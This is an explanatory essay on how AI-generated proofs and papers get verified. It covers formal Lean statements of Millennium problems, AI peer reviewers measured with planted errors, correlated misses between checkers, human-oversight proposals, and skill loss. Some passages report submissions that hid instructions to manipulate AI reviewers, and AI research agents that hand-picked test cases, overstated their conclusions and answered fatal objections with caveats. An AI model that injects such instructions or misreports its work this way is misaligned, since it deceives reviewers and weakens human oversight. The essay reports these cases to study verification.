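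The strongest objection concerns the word "existence". Mathematicians can build the theory by putting space on a grid and making the grid finer. They may be able to show that the approximations stay within bounds without showing that they settle on a single answer. For example, the list 1, −1, 1, −1, … stays within bounds, but every other entry is 1 and the rest are −1, so the list has no single limit. An argument that only guarantees a limit for some of the approximations proves what the official description calls weak existence.

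That description does not accept weak existence as a solution unless other techniques establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the axioms a quantum field theory should satisfy. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, argues that OpenAI proved only weak existence, without comparable properties. According to Mint, the committee judged that the existence part had been achieved. Neither is neutral, since Woit is a harsh critic who calls some of the claims fraudulent and the committee had accepted a role OpenAI offered it. But anyone with the right training can settle the point by listing the properties in the Lean theorem and comparing them with the official text.

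### What the committee has released

The committee had said it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on publishing results called for immediate release. Within hours of the Lean code becoming public, other people had AI agents write explanations of it. Such an explanation starts from an argument known to be valid, but translation can introduce errors in this direction too, so somebody would still have to compare the explanation with the code.

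Woit reports in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that by 26 November the committee had released all 1,147 pages of the manuscript, citing the controversy over its decision. The manuscript also covers quantum chromodynamics, the theory behind Schwartz's calculation, and a theory that would unify several forces. According to Woit, the committee's assessments mainly check that the Lean theorems agree with the written claims, and the assessments for the two additional theories are "highly incomplete". Such checks would therefore not reveal a difference like the one in the Navier–Stokes case, where the formal and written proofs have the same main theorem but different steps.

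Woit also objects to OpenAI's description of the unified theory as a completion of the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles. He points out that the unified theory has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their masses. If he is right, the announcement could be misleading even if the proof is valid. To notice this, a reader has to know what physicists mean by the Standard Model, which they would not learn by assessing the code.

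### The unforced problem and a missing file

The force in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof raises a similar question about what the problem was. Under statements A and B of Clay's official text, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Under C and D, which allow a smooth force, some flow breaks down. OpenAI claims C and D, which count as a solution under the official wording. But according to Scientific American, most experts write the problem without the force because they assumed it made no difference. OpenAI's result leaves open whether a flow can break down without an outside force, so A could still be true.

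On 20 November, the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming a breakdown without force. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, writes that many mathematicians regard this version as the real one. The result would refute A and imply C, since C permits a force of zero.

The paper depends on a numerical certificate, a set of computed values that lets other people confirm a step without repeating the search that found them. For example, a proof might show that some number has a square of exactly 2. The general argument is that if one number's square is below 2 and another's is above, some number between them has a square of exactly 2. The certificate is the pair 1.41 and 1.42, whose squares are 1.9881 and 2.0164. With only the argument, a reader can confirm that the conclusion follows if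 suitable numbers exist, but not that they exist.

Readers of the Navier–Stokes paper were in that position in late November. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) reported that the paper's repository still listed the certificate as unreleased. It also found no one outside the team who had reported confirming that the formal statement correctly states the problem. The claim may well be right, but no outsider, however skilled, can finish checking it until the team releases the certificate.

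### How a formal statement goes wrong

A formal statement is easy to get wrong, as Buzzard's example from Fermat's last theorem showed. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal statements, lists its corrections from 2026. In April its maintainers closed a loophole in the Navier–Stokes statement involving a vacuous condition, one that holds only because there is nothing for it to apply to. In September, after an independent review, they corrected the degree of smoothness required and a condition in the Yang–Mills statement that was stated in the wrong direction.

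The maintainers also removed a Navier–Stokes statement that joined alternatives with "or". Such a statement can be provable without solving the problem. In Clay's formulation, if A is false, some unforced flow breaks down, which is a case of C. "A or C" is therefore true regardless of how fluids behave, and Lean would accept a few lines of logic as a proof of it. The maintainers removed the combined statement in June, but it returned in July and they removed it again in September.

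Judging such a statement requires knowing the field's definitions, Lean's conventions, such as using 0 when a smallest number doesn't exist, and what specialists have taken the problem to mean. A mathematician could know all this and still be unable to follow 1,147 pages on Yang–Mills theory. Few people outside the field know it, though, and general knowledge of Lean would not have alerted anyone to weak existence or the Higgs field.

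The skill also applies only to the statement. A mathematician who wants to use the estimate with four derivatives from the Navier–Stokes paper in their own work still has to check the written proof of that lemma, or find someone who can. The AI companies are doing only part of the job, as Buzzard told mathematicians at the Royal Society in October.

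## AI systems as checkers: a conference with AI authors and AI reviewers

Few people have time to read a 1,147-page manuscript, so researchers have begun asking AI systems to do it. Agents4Science, an online conference held on 22 October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its main author and used language models to write the first reviews. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), who organised the conference, describe it in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*.

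### From 315 submissions to 48 papers

The organisers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then weighed both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers.

Before the conference, the organisers adjusted the instructions until the AI scores followed those of human reviewers on past machine-learning papers. Even so, the average score at the conference was 2.3 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude and 4.2 from Gemini. On the 79 papers that people also read, GPT-5's scores differed from the human ones by 0.9 points on average, Claude's by 1.1 and Gemini's by 2.7. Gemini's higher scores affected which papers reached human reviewers, since a paper with a 3 from each of the other two models could pass with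 a 6 from Gemini.

The AI reviewers found real mistakes. One pointed out that a paper gave a statistic as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. All three models noticed that another paper's abstract did not match its contents. But Gemini described one submission as "technically flawless", although the human reviewer suspected that its authors had left experiments unfinished or reported only the good results.

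Bianchi and colleagues give examples like these but do not count the errors that either kind of reviewer missed. They also cannot say how many sound papers the AI reviewers rejected, because no expert read the 174 that scored below 4.

Two submissions contained instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, a trick that would not work on a human reader. The organisers' software caught both. It also searched the web for every cited work and found no match for at least one reference in 142 of the 253 papers.

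### Planting errors to count the misses

Researchers can measure how many errors a reviewer misses by putting known errors into papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and included swapped digits, flipped signs in equations, misquoted sources and contradictions between sections. Each altered copy had three or four errors, and the researchers used an unaltered copy of each paper to measure false alarms.

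The team ran twelve reviewing systems on the papers. One was its own program, Skepthical, which has to open the cited papers and can check equations and numbers by running software. The others included language models given either a one-sentence request for a referee report or nearly 6,000 words of instructions. The table gives some of the astrophysics results. The last column shows what share of each system's objections to unaltered papers AI judges considered clearly false.

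| System | Citation errors caught | Numerical errors caught | Mathematical errors caught | Other errors caught | All errors caught | False objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 70.6% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61.3% | 3.4% |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22% | 80% | 74% | 67% | 60.5% | 8.7% |
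| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4% | 13% | 2% | 27% | 11.9% | 7.0% |

Claude Code did well on numbers because it wrote small programs to recalculate them. It never downloaded the cited papers, though it could have, which helps explain its low score on citations. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with long instructions caught 81% of all errors, and 58% of citation errors without opening any source. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models know that literature better. A model may therefore be able to check citations in one field but not in another, and readers may not be able to tell which from its review.

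False objections were concentrated in mathematics. Across the leading systems, the judges rejected 30% of the mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of the general ones. An author who receives a mathematical objection should therefore work through the equation before changing it. Catching more errors can also mean more false objections. With a medium-length, 471-word prompt, GPT-5.5's catch rate in astrophysics rose from 60.5% to 68.9%, but the share of false objections rose from 8.7% to 17.1%.

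These figures have a weakness, because AI models decided whether a review had caught an error, and the team compared those decisions with a person's on only one paper.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tests AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. Litvak's first errors were too easy to catch, so he made the test harder by deleting information as well as changing it. GPT-5.5 caught the most errors, 71, and a commercial service called Reviewer3 caught the fewest, 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. For instance, Litvak had removed one paper's preregistration details and its statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask for these, because without them readers cannot tell whether the authors searched for a significant result.

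Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and somebody would have to sort the useful ones from the rest.

A checker that does very well on planted errors can still raise many false alarms on ordinary papers. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a checker that found 67 of 68 planted faults, all fake citations or broken cross-references, without a false alarm. The developers then ran it on ordinary papers and had an AI model judge 379 of its most prominent findings. The model rated 14% as right, 60% as false and 26% as uncertain, so a reader would go through about seven findings for each confirmed problem. Most of the false alarms came from searches for the titles of cited works. The Agents4Science organisers used a similar kind of search, so some of the references they flagged may exist.

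Evidence on naturally occurring errors is scarcer. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used 26 mathematics and computer science papers containing 29 real errors in equations or proofs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of the errors without the extra steps that the tool adds. Google was testing its own model, but it did not invent the errors. The result is well above the 21% that *The Verification Bottleneck* gives for scientific manuscripts, though the two figures may come from different sets of papers.

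### How AI criticism compares with human criticism

In a study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 specialist scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could read the papers' code and search the web.

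The specialists rated 92% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer as correct, compared with 86% for GPT-5.2, 84% for Claude and 82% for Gemini. The worst human reviewers scored 79%. But the AI systems' correct criticisms tended to be more significant. When Kim and colleagues counted only criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported, GPT-5.2 scored 60% and the best human reviewers 48%.

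That comparison somewhat favors the AI systems, because they could make at most five criticisms per paper, which left less room for trivial ones, while human reviewers had no limit. The specialists also traced many of the AI systems' wrong criticisms to a lack of knowledge about a subfield's usual methods. A method that looks careless to an outsider may be standard for good reason, and an editor without that background could easily accept the criticism.

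About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms appeared in none of the human reviews, and the specialists judged 82% of these to be correct. But a panel of three AI reviewers made only 46% of the criticisms that human reviewers made, although it commented on the same part of the paper for 83% of them.

### Why a second AI opinion can be worth little

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss the same error only 1% of the time. If they always miss the same errors, both miss 10%. The correlation between their misses, ρ, measures how far they are from the first case towards the second. For two checkers that each miss a share *p* of errors,

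P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the chance that both checkers miss an error is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The second checker then catches 45% of the errors that the first one missed, instead of the 90% it would catch if their misses were independent.

Zubeldia and colleagues measured the correlation between different reviewing systems' misses on the astrophysics papers. It ranged from about 0.2 to 0.54 across pairs of systems. Skepthical missed 29% of the errors and Claude Code with long instructions missed 39%, with a correlation of 0.27. This implies that about 17% of errors got past both, compared with 11% if their misses had been independent. For citation errors, the correlation was only about 0.04, but each system missed so many that about 40% got past both.

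All 11 systems that Litvak lists missed the same seven errors out of 100. If they had missed errors independently, the chance that all of them would miss a particular error would be about one in 6,500. Some errors are hard for every model, and adding models does little to catch them. Litvak reports that running the same model three times did not help, whereas pooling models from different companies helped considerably.

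Kim and colleagues found more overlap among AI reviewers than among people. When they paired criticisms from two different AI systems, about 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers. The limit of five criticisms may explain part of the gap, since reviewers who can raise only a few points are more likely to choose the same ones. Still, replacing one human reviewer with an AI system barely changed the variety of criticism, though replacing all of them would reduce it.

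A different kind of check is often more useful than another model. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) tested three ways of finding errors in data that software had collected from scientific papers. Checking whether the quantities in a record were physically consistent caught 33% of the errors, and nearly every record it flagged was wrong. Comparing values from several sources caught 58%, and an AI audit caught 72% but with more false alarms. Together the three methods caught 81%, compared with the roughly 92% expected if their misses had been independent. Most of the remaining errors were plausible values, which are hard to detect with any of the three methods.

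### Three proposals for what people should keep

If AI systems miss the same errors, people have to do part of the checking, and several groups have proposed which part. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) limits the human's work to four decisions. Before any check, the person states the claims and what would count as confirming them. After software has run the checks, the person reviews how it interpreted each claim. An audit, which an AI system may carry out, then lists the differences between the claims and what the software checked, and the person decides what to do about each. Finally, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts and confirms the record of who contributed what.

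Eigner and colleagues demonstrated the first stages on two claims. One was that the maximum of *x*e^(−*x*) for *x* ≥ 0 is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is true if 0.37 is rounded and false if it is exact. The AI system split the claim into these two readings and had Wolfram Language, MATLAB and Lean check each one. Wolfram Language and Lean refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, while MATLAB could not settle either. Only the person who made the claim can say which reading they meant.

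They did not run the audit, and they say the example is not an evaluation. The same AI system wrote the code for all three tools, so it could have misread a claim the same way three times. The separately written kernels that checked the Riemann proof would not catch this kind of error, because they all check the same formal statement.

Medvedev and colleagues have the person approve the assumptions and conclusions while Lean checks the steps between them, as in the example of the black balls. Both AI agents reached correct answers on all four everyday problems. In each run, a person reviewed the work one to six times and Lean checked it two to 43 times. The person has to read the assumptions as Lean code, which Eigner and colleagues do not require. Medvedev and colleagues suggest that specialists could build databases of certified assumptions. These would reduce the reading but would not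 show whether an assumption suits a particular lake or coffee cup.

The third proposal grades checks that have already been done. *From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) proposes it for information theory, the mathematics of storing and transmitting data. A proof gets A-0 if nobody has fully checked its reasoning, A-1 if its authors or their collaborators have, A-2 if an independent expert has, and A-3 if a proof assistant such as Lean has. A separate scale, from N-0 to N-3, covers any computation the proof depends on.

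The separate scales are useful because a correct computation can make it easy to miss an unchecked argument. One result graded by Tian and Narayanan estimates how much information can get through a channel that randomly deletes bits. The numerical part got N-2 because software had rigorously checked it. The reasoning got A-0 because AI agents had developed the proof and the author had said that he did not fully understand it. Even an accurate computation does not prove the theorem if the argument connecting them is wrong.

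Tian and Narayanan graded 24 results. Seven reached A-3, six were A-1, one was either A-1 or A-2, and one was A-0. The other nine had no A grade because the published information did not show who had checked the reasoning. So none of the 24 results had clearly documented independent expert checking, which is the usual aim of refereeing. The grades depend on what researchers disclose and on the graders' judgement, and one of the A-1 results is Tian's own. Tian and Narayanan acknowledge that even the highest grade does not guarantee that anyone has compared the formal statement with the published theorem.

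| Proposal | What people do | What they need to know | Trial so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigner and colleagues | State the claims, settle their meaning, rule on mismatches and accept the verdicts | What the claim means and which mismatches matter, but not how to write code or proofs | Two short claims, without the audit |
| Medvedev and colleagues | Approve or reject assumptions and conclusions | How the thing under study behaves, and how to read Lean | Four everyday problems, with two AI agents |
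| Tian and Narayanan | Check the reasoning, or compare a formal statement with the theorem, and report what they checked | The mathematics of the proof for A-1 and A-2, or the definitions in the statement for A-3 | Grading of 24 results from public accounts |

None of these trials tested how well people make the decisions. Researchers could test this by planting bad assumptions and misread claims and counting how many the human misses, much as Zubeldia and colleagues did with AI reviewers. People may not do better with AI help, since the teams found fewer major coding errors when they had ChatGPT.

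Such a test should include cases where information is missing. A person who approves a list of assumptions can reject a bad one, but may not notice that a necessary one is absent. Lean would reject a proof that needed a missing assumption, but it would not reveal that a psychologist had measured six outcomes and reported one, because a proof about that outcome does not depend on the other five.

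## Can people check what they could not have produced?

The proposals for sharing the work of checking all leave some decisions to people, many of whom could not have produced the result themselves. Some writers think this matters little, because checking is usually easier than producing. Others think sound checking takes much of the same skill.

### Answers that are easy to check

To find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, a solver who divides by each prime in turn will fail 22 times before reaching 83, unless they notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7². Anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication. The gap between finding and checking widens as numbers grow. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can check a proposed pair of factors in a split second, but finding them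 is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on that difficulty.

Less mathematical tasks can have the same asymmetry. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that Sudoku takes a long time to solve but little time to check. He adds that a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, whereas a user can quickly see whether the site works.

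People also judge work they could not make, and a restaurant critic may be a poor cook. The sociologists Collins and Evans call this ability connoisseurship in their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*. It works better for some qualities than for others. A diner can tell whether a chicken dish tastes good but not whether it carries salmonella.

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, relies on the asymmetry in his plans for supervising AI systems. In his essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he calls it a very general principle. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he concedes that people will struggle to evaluate a whole code base written by a language model, because it may contain many subtle bugs. But he argues that if another model points out a possible bug, confirming it is much easier than finding it. The study of AI reviewers by Kim and colleagues offers some support,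 since their 45 scientists spent an average of about ten minutes rating each criticism of a paper. But those scientists were specialists, and the AI reviewers had already searched the papers for problems.

### Wentworth's objection

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the general principle that checking is easier than producing. He traces the principle to complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems need. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are hard to solve, which would make checking them easier than solving them. Wentworth objects that this is little evidence about problems in general, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

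His counterexample is a program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, since one that prints a word and ends will do. But no method can determine for every program whether it stops, so no checker can reliably judge every program they might be given.

One reader replied that a checker can send back any program that does not obviously stop. The reader compared this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Confirming that a 6.0000001-inch pile is tall enough takes very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Another reader objected that Wentworth's programmer had given no evidence that the program stops. If the program came with a proof, the checker would only have to check the proof.

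A third reader suggested a better counterexample, a number that is the product of exactly two primes. Anyone with a computer can make one by multiplying two large primes, but a person who receives only the product has to factor it to be sure. If the maker also supplies the two primes, the check is easy. The difficulty of a check therefore depends partly on the evidence that comes with the result. People could certify a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day because Claude had written it in a form that a kernel can check. They could not have run that check if they had received only the claim that the hypothesis is true.

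According to a more technical reply in the same discussion, someone who can solve a problem can check another person's yes-or-no answer by solving the problem again and comparing, so for them checking need never be harder than solving. This is re-derivation, which Schwartz used whenever he doubted one of Claude's formulas. A checker who can't solve the problem can't do this and has to rely on some other check or on the evidence supplied.

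### Flaws that the checker does not know about

In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth gives everyday examples from his house, including his fridge, chair and water bottle. He predicts that if he researched any of them in depth, he would usually find faults that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He missed these faults when buying them because he did not know what to pay attention to. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers cannot see.

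One reader had the opposite experience, and usually found on closer study that popular products contained clever ideas he had not noticed. In any case, a buyer who is bad at judging fridges would probably be worse at building one, so Wentworth's faulty fridge shows that checking can be hard, not that it is harder than producing. For someone deciding whether to accept a scientific result, the difficulty of checking it matters more than whether producing it would be harder. A reader who misses most of the errors in a proof cannot rely on their own check, even if they would have done worse at writing the proof.

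Wentworth and Wei reach different conclusions about software partly because they have different claims in mind. A user can show that a website accepts photos by uploading one. Wentworth imagines outsourcing part of an app and asks whether he could confirm that the contractor's code has no security holes. He would have to rule out every possible attack, including ones he has never heard of. Scientific results also involve both kinds of claim. A chemist can show that a drug reduced scarring in a dish of cells, but to show that only the drug could explain the reduction, the chemist has to think of the other explanations.

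Another reader pointed out that someone writing a program can also stay within techniques they understand, while someone checking it has to deal with whatever techniques it uses.

This is the strongest reason to think checkers need to have done the work themselves. Schwartz needed that kind of experience to notice the stray log(4π). People can pass on part of this knowledge without passing on the whole skill. A checklist can remind an auditor to count rows after joining two tables or to look for patients who appear in both the training and the test data. But a checklist covers only mistakes somebody has already seen, and AI systems may make unfamiliar ones.

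Wentworth's critic agreed with him that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but thought it quite easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. Wentworth replied that people who could not recognise a flaw would not know they had missed it, so a lack of known counterexamples proves little. The critic answered that he had looked at some results from a contest for programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody had pointed them out.

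Much therefore depends on whether a person or an AI system points out the important flaws. In Litvak's test of AI reviewers, all the reviewers missed the same seven deletions, so a human editor relying on their reviews would have had no chance to confirm those deletions.

### A sociologist passes as a physicist

Collins and Evans place the interactional expert between the outsider and the person who does the work. In their account, people acquire expertise by spending time in a community that already has it. Contributory experts learn by doing the community's work, while interactional experts learn by talking with its members for years, until they can discuss the work as insiders do.

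Reading alone is not enough, because a field shares much of its knowledge in conversation. In Collins's standard example, a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave research, linked pulses in his detectors to bursts of gamma rays from space. The paper looks like an ordinary article, but physicists had stopped trusting Weber's detections years earlier and ignored it. An outsider could learn this only by talking to them.

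Collins and Evans tested the idea with imitation games, in which a judge reads answers and tries to tell a real member of a group from a pretender. In *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), they and two colleagues reported that colour-blind people, who have spent their lives among people who talk about colour, could pass as people who see colours normally. People without perfect pitch, who rarely hear others discuss it in detail, could not pass as people who have it.

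Collins then took the test himself. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists since the 1970s but did not do their research. According to *Nature*'s *Sociologist fools physics judges* (2006), an expert in the field set seven questions, which Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered. Nine researchers in the field then read both sets of answers without knowing who had written which. Seven could not decide which set was the physicist's, and two chose Collins's.

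The questions were not trivial. One described a theory in which a passing gravitational wave makes a ring of particles grow and shrink while staying circular, and asked whether a laser detector could measure this. In the standard theory, a wave stretches the ring in one direction while squeezing it at right angles, so someone who had only memorised facts from that theory would have struggled.

The test shows that a person can acquire a field's language and much of its judgement without doing its research. With only nine judges and one sociologist, who had about three decades of exposure, it was too small to show how often or how quickly this happens. It also did not measure whether Collins could find an error. An expert chose the questions, whereas someone checking a paper has to decide alone what is worth asking. The judges assessed whether the answers sounded like a physicist's, but an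 answer can sound right and be wrong. Claude's factorization formula for Schwartz was wrong, but it sounded right and he believed it at first.

Collins and Evans think interactional expertise is useful for judging other people's work. They describe it as the common language of peer review and funding committees, since reviewers have seldom done exactly the work they are assessing. In *Rethinking Expertise*, however, they argue that people can reliably rank specialists who know less than they do, but not those who know more. If that also applies to machines, a checker will be least reliable when an AI system knows more than the checker does. A better test of checking would give Collins and several physicists the same manuscripts with planted errors and compare what they found.

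### What expert reviewers miss

Medical researchers have run such a test on reviewers, although without the comparison. Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method inserted. They randomly assigned the reviewers to a face-to-face training session, a self-study package or no training.

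Before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%). They found 2.71 in the second paper and 3.0 in the third, and training had only a slight effect. The error they noticed most often was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with under 40% of the others.

Three such reviewers together would still miss about 36% of the errors, or more if they tend to overlook the same ones. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to expect reviewers to detect most major errors, especially errors about the context of a study.

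Because the researchers planted the errors, they could count the misses, and random assignment makes the comparison of training methods fair. But planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and the reviewers were busy and might have found more if a patient's treatment had depended on it. Journals generally choose reviewers who do research themselves, so the result suggests that expertise in producing research is not enough to check it well. It does not show whether that expertise is necessary, because the study had no group without it.

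Experts also disagree about overall quality. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent some submissions to two separate committees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that repeating the process would have led to the rejection of about half of the accepted papers. So an expert's verdict on an AI system's paper is also a noisy measurement.

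### Checking skill after AI does the work

If people learn to find errors by making them, AI tools that prevent the errors might also prevent the learning. Shen and Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) with 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two exercises. A randomly chosen half could ask a GPT-4o assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

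The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic, which employs one of the researchers and ran the fellowship that supported the research. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15% rather than 17%, but the group without AI clearly scored higher either way (p = 0.01). The AI group was not significantly faster.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors in code, and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them. This fits the argument that checkers learn from their own mistakes, but the breakdown by question type is weaker evidence than the overall result because they had not planned it in advance.

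How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four participants had it write everything and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others also had it write the code, then asked follow-up questions until they understood it, and averaged 86%. Seven asked only conceptual questions and averaged 65%. The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable programmers may have asked more questions.

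Shen and Tamkin assigned participants at random, so they can attribute the overall gap to the AI assistant, provided that participants followed their assignments. In an early pilot, 35% of those told not to use AI used it anyway, so the researchers later checked screen recordings. The experiment covered only one library, less than an hour of learning and a quiz taken immediately afterwards. It measured knowledge that a checker would need, but not how well people check code written by AI.

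*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People solved puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI system for help, and the cost of each request varied. They asked more often when help cost less. Those who asked did worse once help was gone, and predictions based on their assisted performance overestimated how well they would do alone. An employer who judged a checker's skill by work done with AI could overestimate it in the same way. However, people chose whether to ask, so those who asked may have differed from the rest to begin with.

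Experienced people may lose skills as well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced software that highlights possible growths on the video. The researchers looked only at examinations done without it and calculated the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

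That share fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Unaided detection fell when the software came into use, but the study was observational and can't establish that the software caused the fall. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without the software, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments for age and sex missed. The study can't show whether the effect would last, or whether it extends to work that depends less on sustained attention to a screen.

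*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments have repeatedly found better performance with AI and flat or reduced ability without it, and that the outcome depends greatly on how the help is designed. It does not claim that AI is already eroding skills on a large scale. Experiments can measure learning only in small groups, and records of how millions of people use AI do not show what those people can do alone.

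### Authors grade AI answers to their own questions

Kirgis and colleagues wanted judges who knew a research question as well as anyone could. They took the questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave them to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike those it was built for. Each agent had six days, a $3,000 budget for calls to the model, and additional computing credits. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers.

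The agents did all the engineering, searched the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The paper on tabular data scored 1 out of 6 and the one on personalities scored 2, both clear rejections. The agent working on tabular data discarded all six of its approaches within 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called this a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts. David Africa, who reviewed the personalities paper, thought the agent had picked its test cases by hand.

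An auditor who only reran the code would probably have found little wrong, because the agents supplied scripts that reproduced their results. The faults were in the choice of data and in the conclusions. An AI reviewer that the agents consulted raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance. But it listed the fatal objections, which the authors recognized as decisive, among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

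The study cannot show that only somebody who has done the research could have made that judgement, because it covered just two papers and had no graders without the authors' experience. The graders had spent months on their own approaches and knew that an AI system had written the papers, so they may have been harsher than other reviewers. Both papers were poor, so the study also cannot show whether the graders or the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one. A repeat of the tabular task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar faults, but stronger models have appeared since.

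### The missing comparison

None of these studies, or the tests described in earlier sections, gave the same AI results to people who could have produced them and people who could not, and then counted the errors each group missed. The referees for First Proof and the scientists who rated criticisms for Kim and colleagues were all experts. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues included only novices and did not ask them to check anything. The teams that audited published code ranged from master's students to professors, but the organisers compared teams with and without ChatGPT, and people had written the code. It therefore remains an open question whether people must be able to produce a result to check it soundly.

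Researchers could answer this question one field at a time. They would plant errors in some AI-written analyses, leave others untouched to measure false rejections, and recruit three groups: analysts in the field, people who have worked closely with analysts but do not do the analyses themselves, and general readers with scientific training. Half of each group would choose their own checks, and the other half would receive a list chosen by experts. If the people who had worked closely with analysts did as well as the analysts only when they had the list, interactional expertise would be enough for running checks and interpreting the results but not for choosing the checks.

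The samples need not be enormous. To detect a difference between catching 60% and 45% of errors with the usual 80% power, each group would need to make about 170 judgements. Seventeen people per group could do this by checking ten planted errors each, but perhaps twice as many would be needed because one person's judgements tend to resemble one another.

### Verified but not understood

Someone can check a result without error and still not know why it is true. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) bases a theory of AI's place in research on this difference between verification and understanding. In their theory, a finding is verified when somebody has checked it by methods the scientific community accepts, and understood when members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it.

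They would let researchers use AI extensively for checking if the researchers already understand the work. When a mathematician writes a proof and an AI system translates it into Lean, a successful check adds certainty, and the mathematician still understands the proof. When an AI system did the original work, the same check leaves the result verified but not understood. This is the case for the Riemann hypothesis, at least until mathematicians can explain the proof that Lean's kernel accepted.

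Computers raised this problem long before AI. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check more cases than any person could. Heidari and Mohseni think that mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand the program that checked the cases. An AI system may produce a proof whose strategy nobody has understood.

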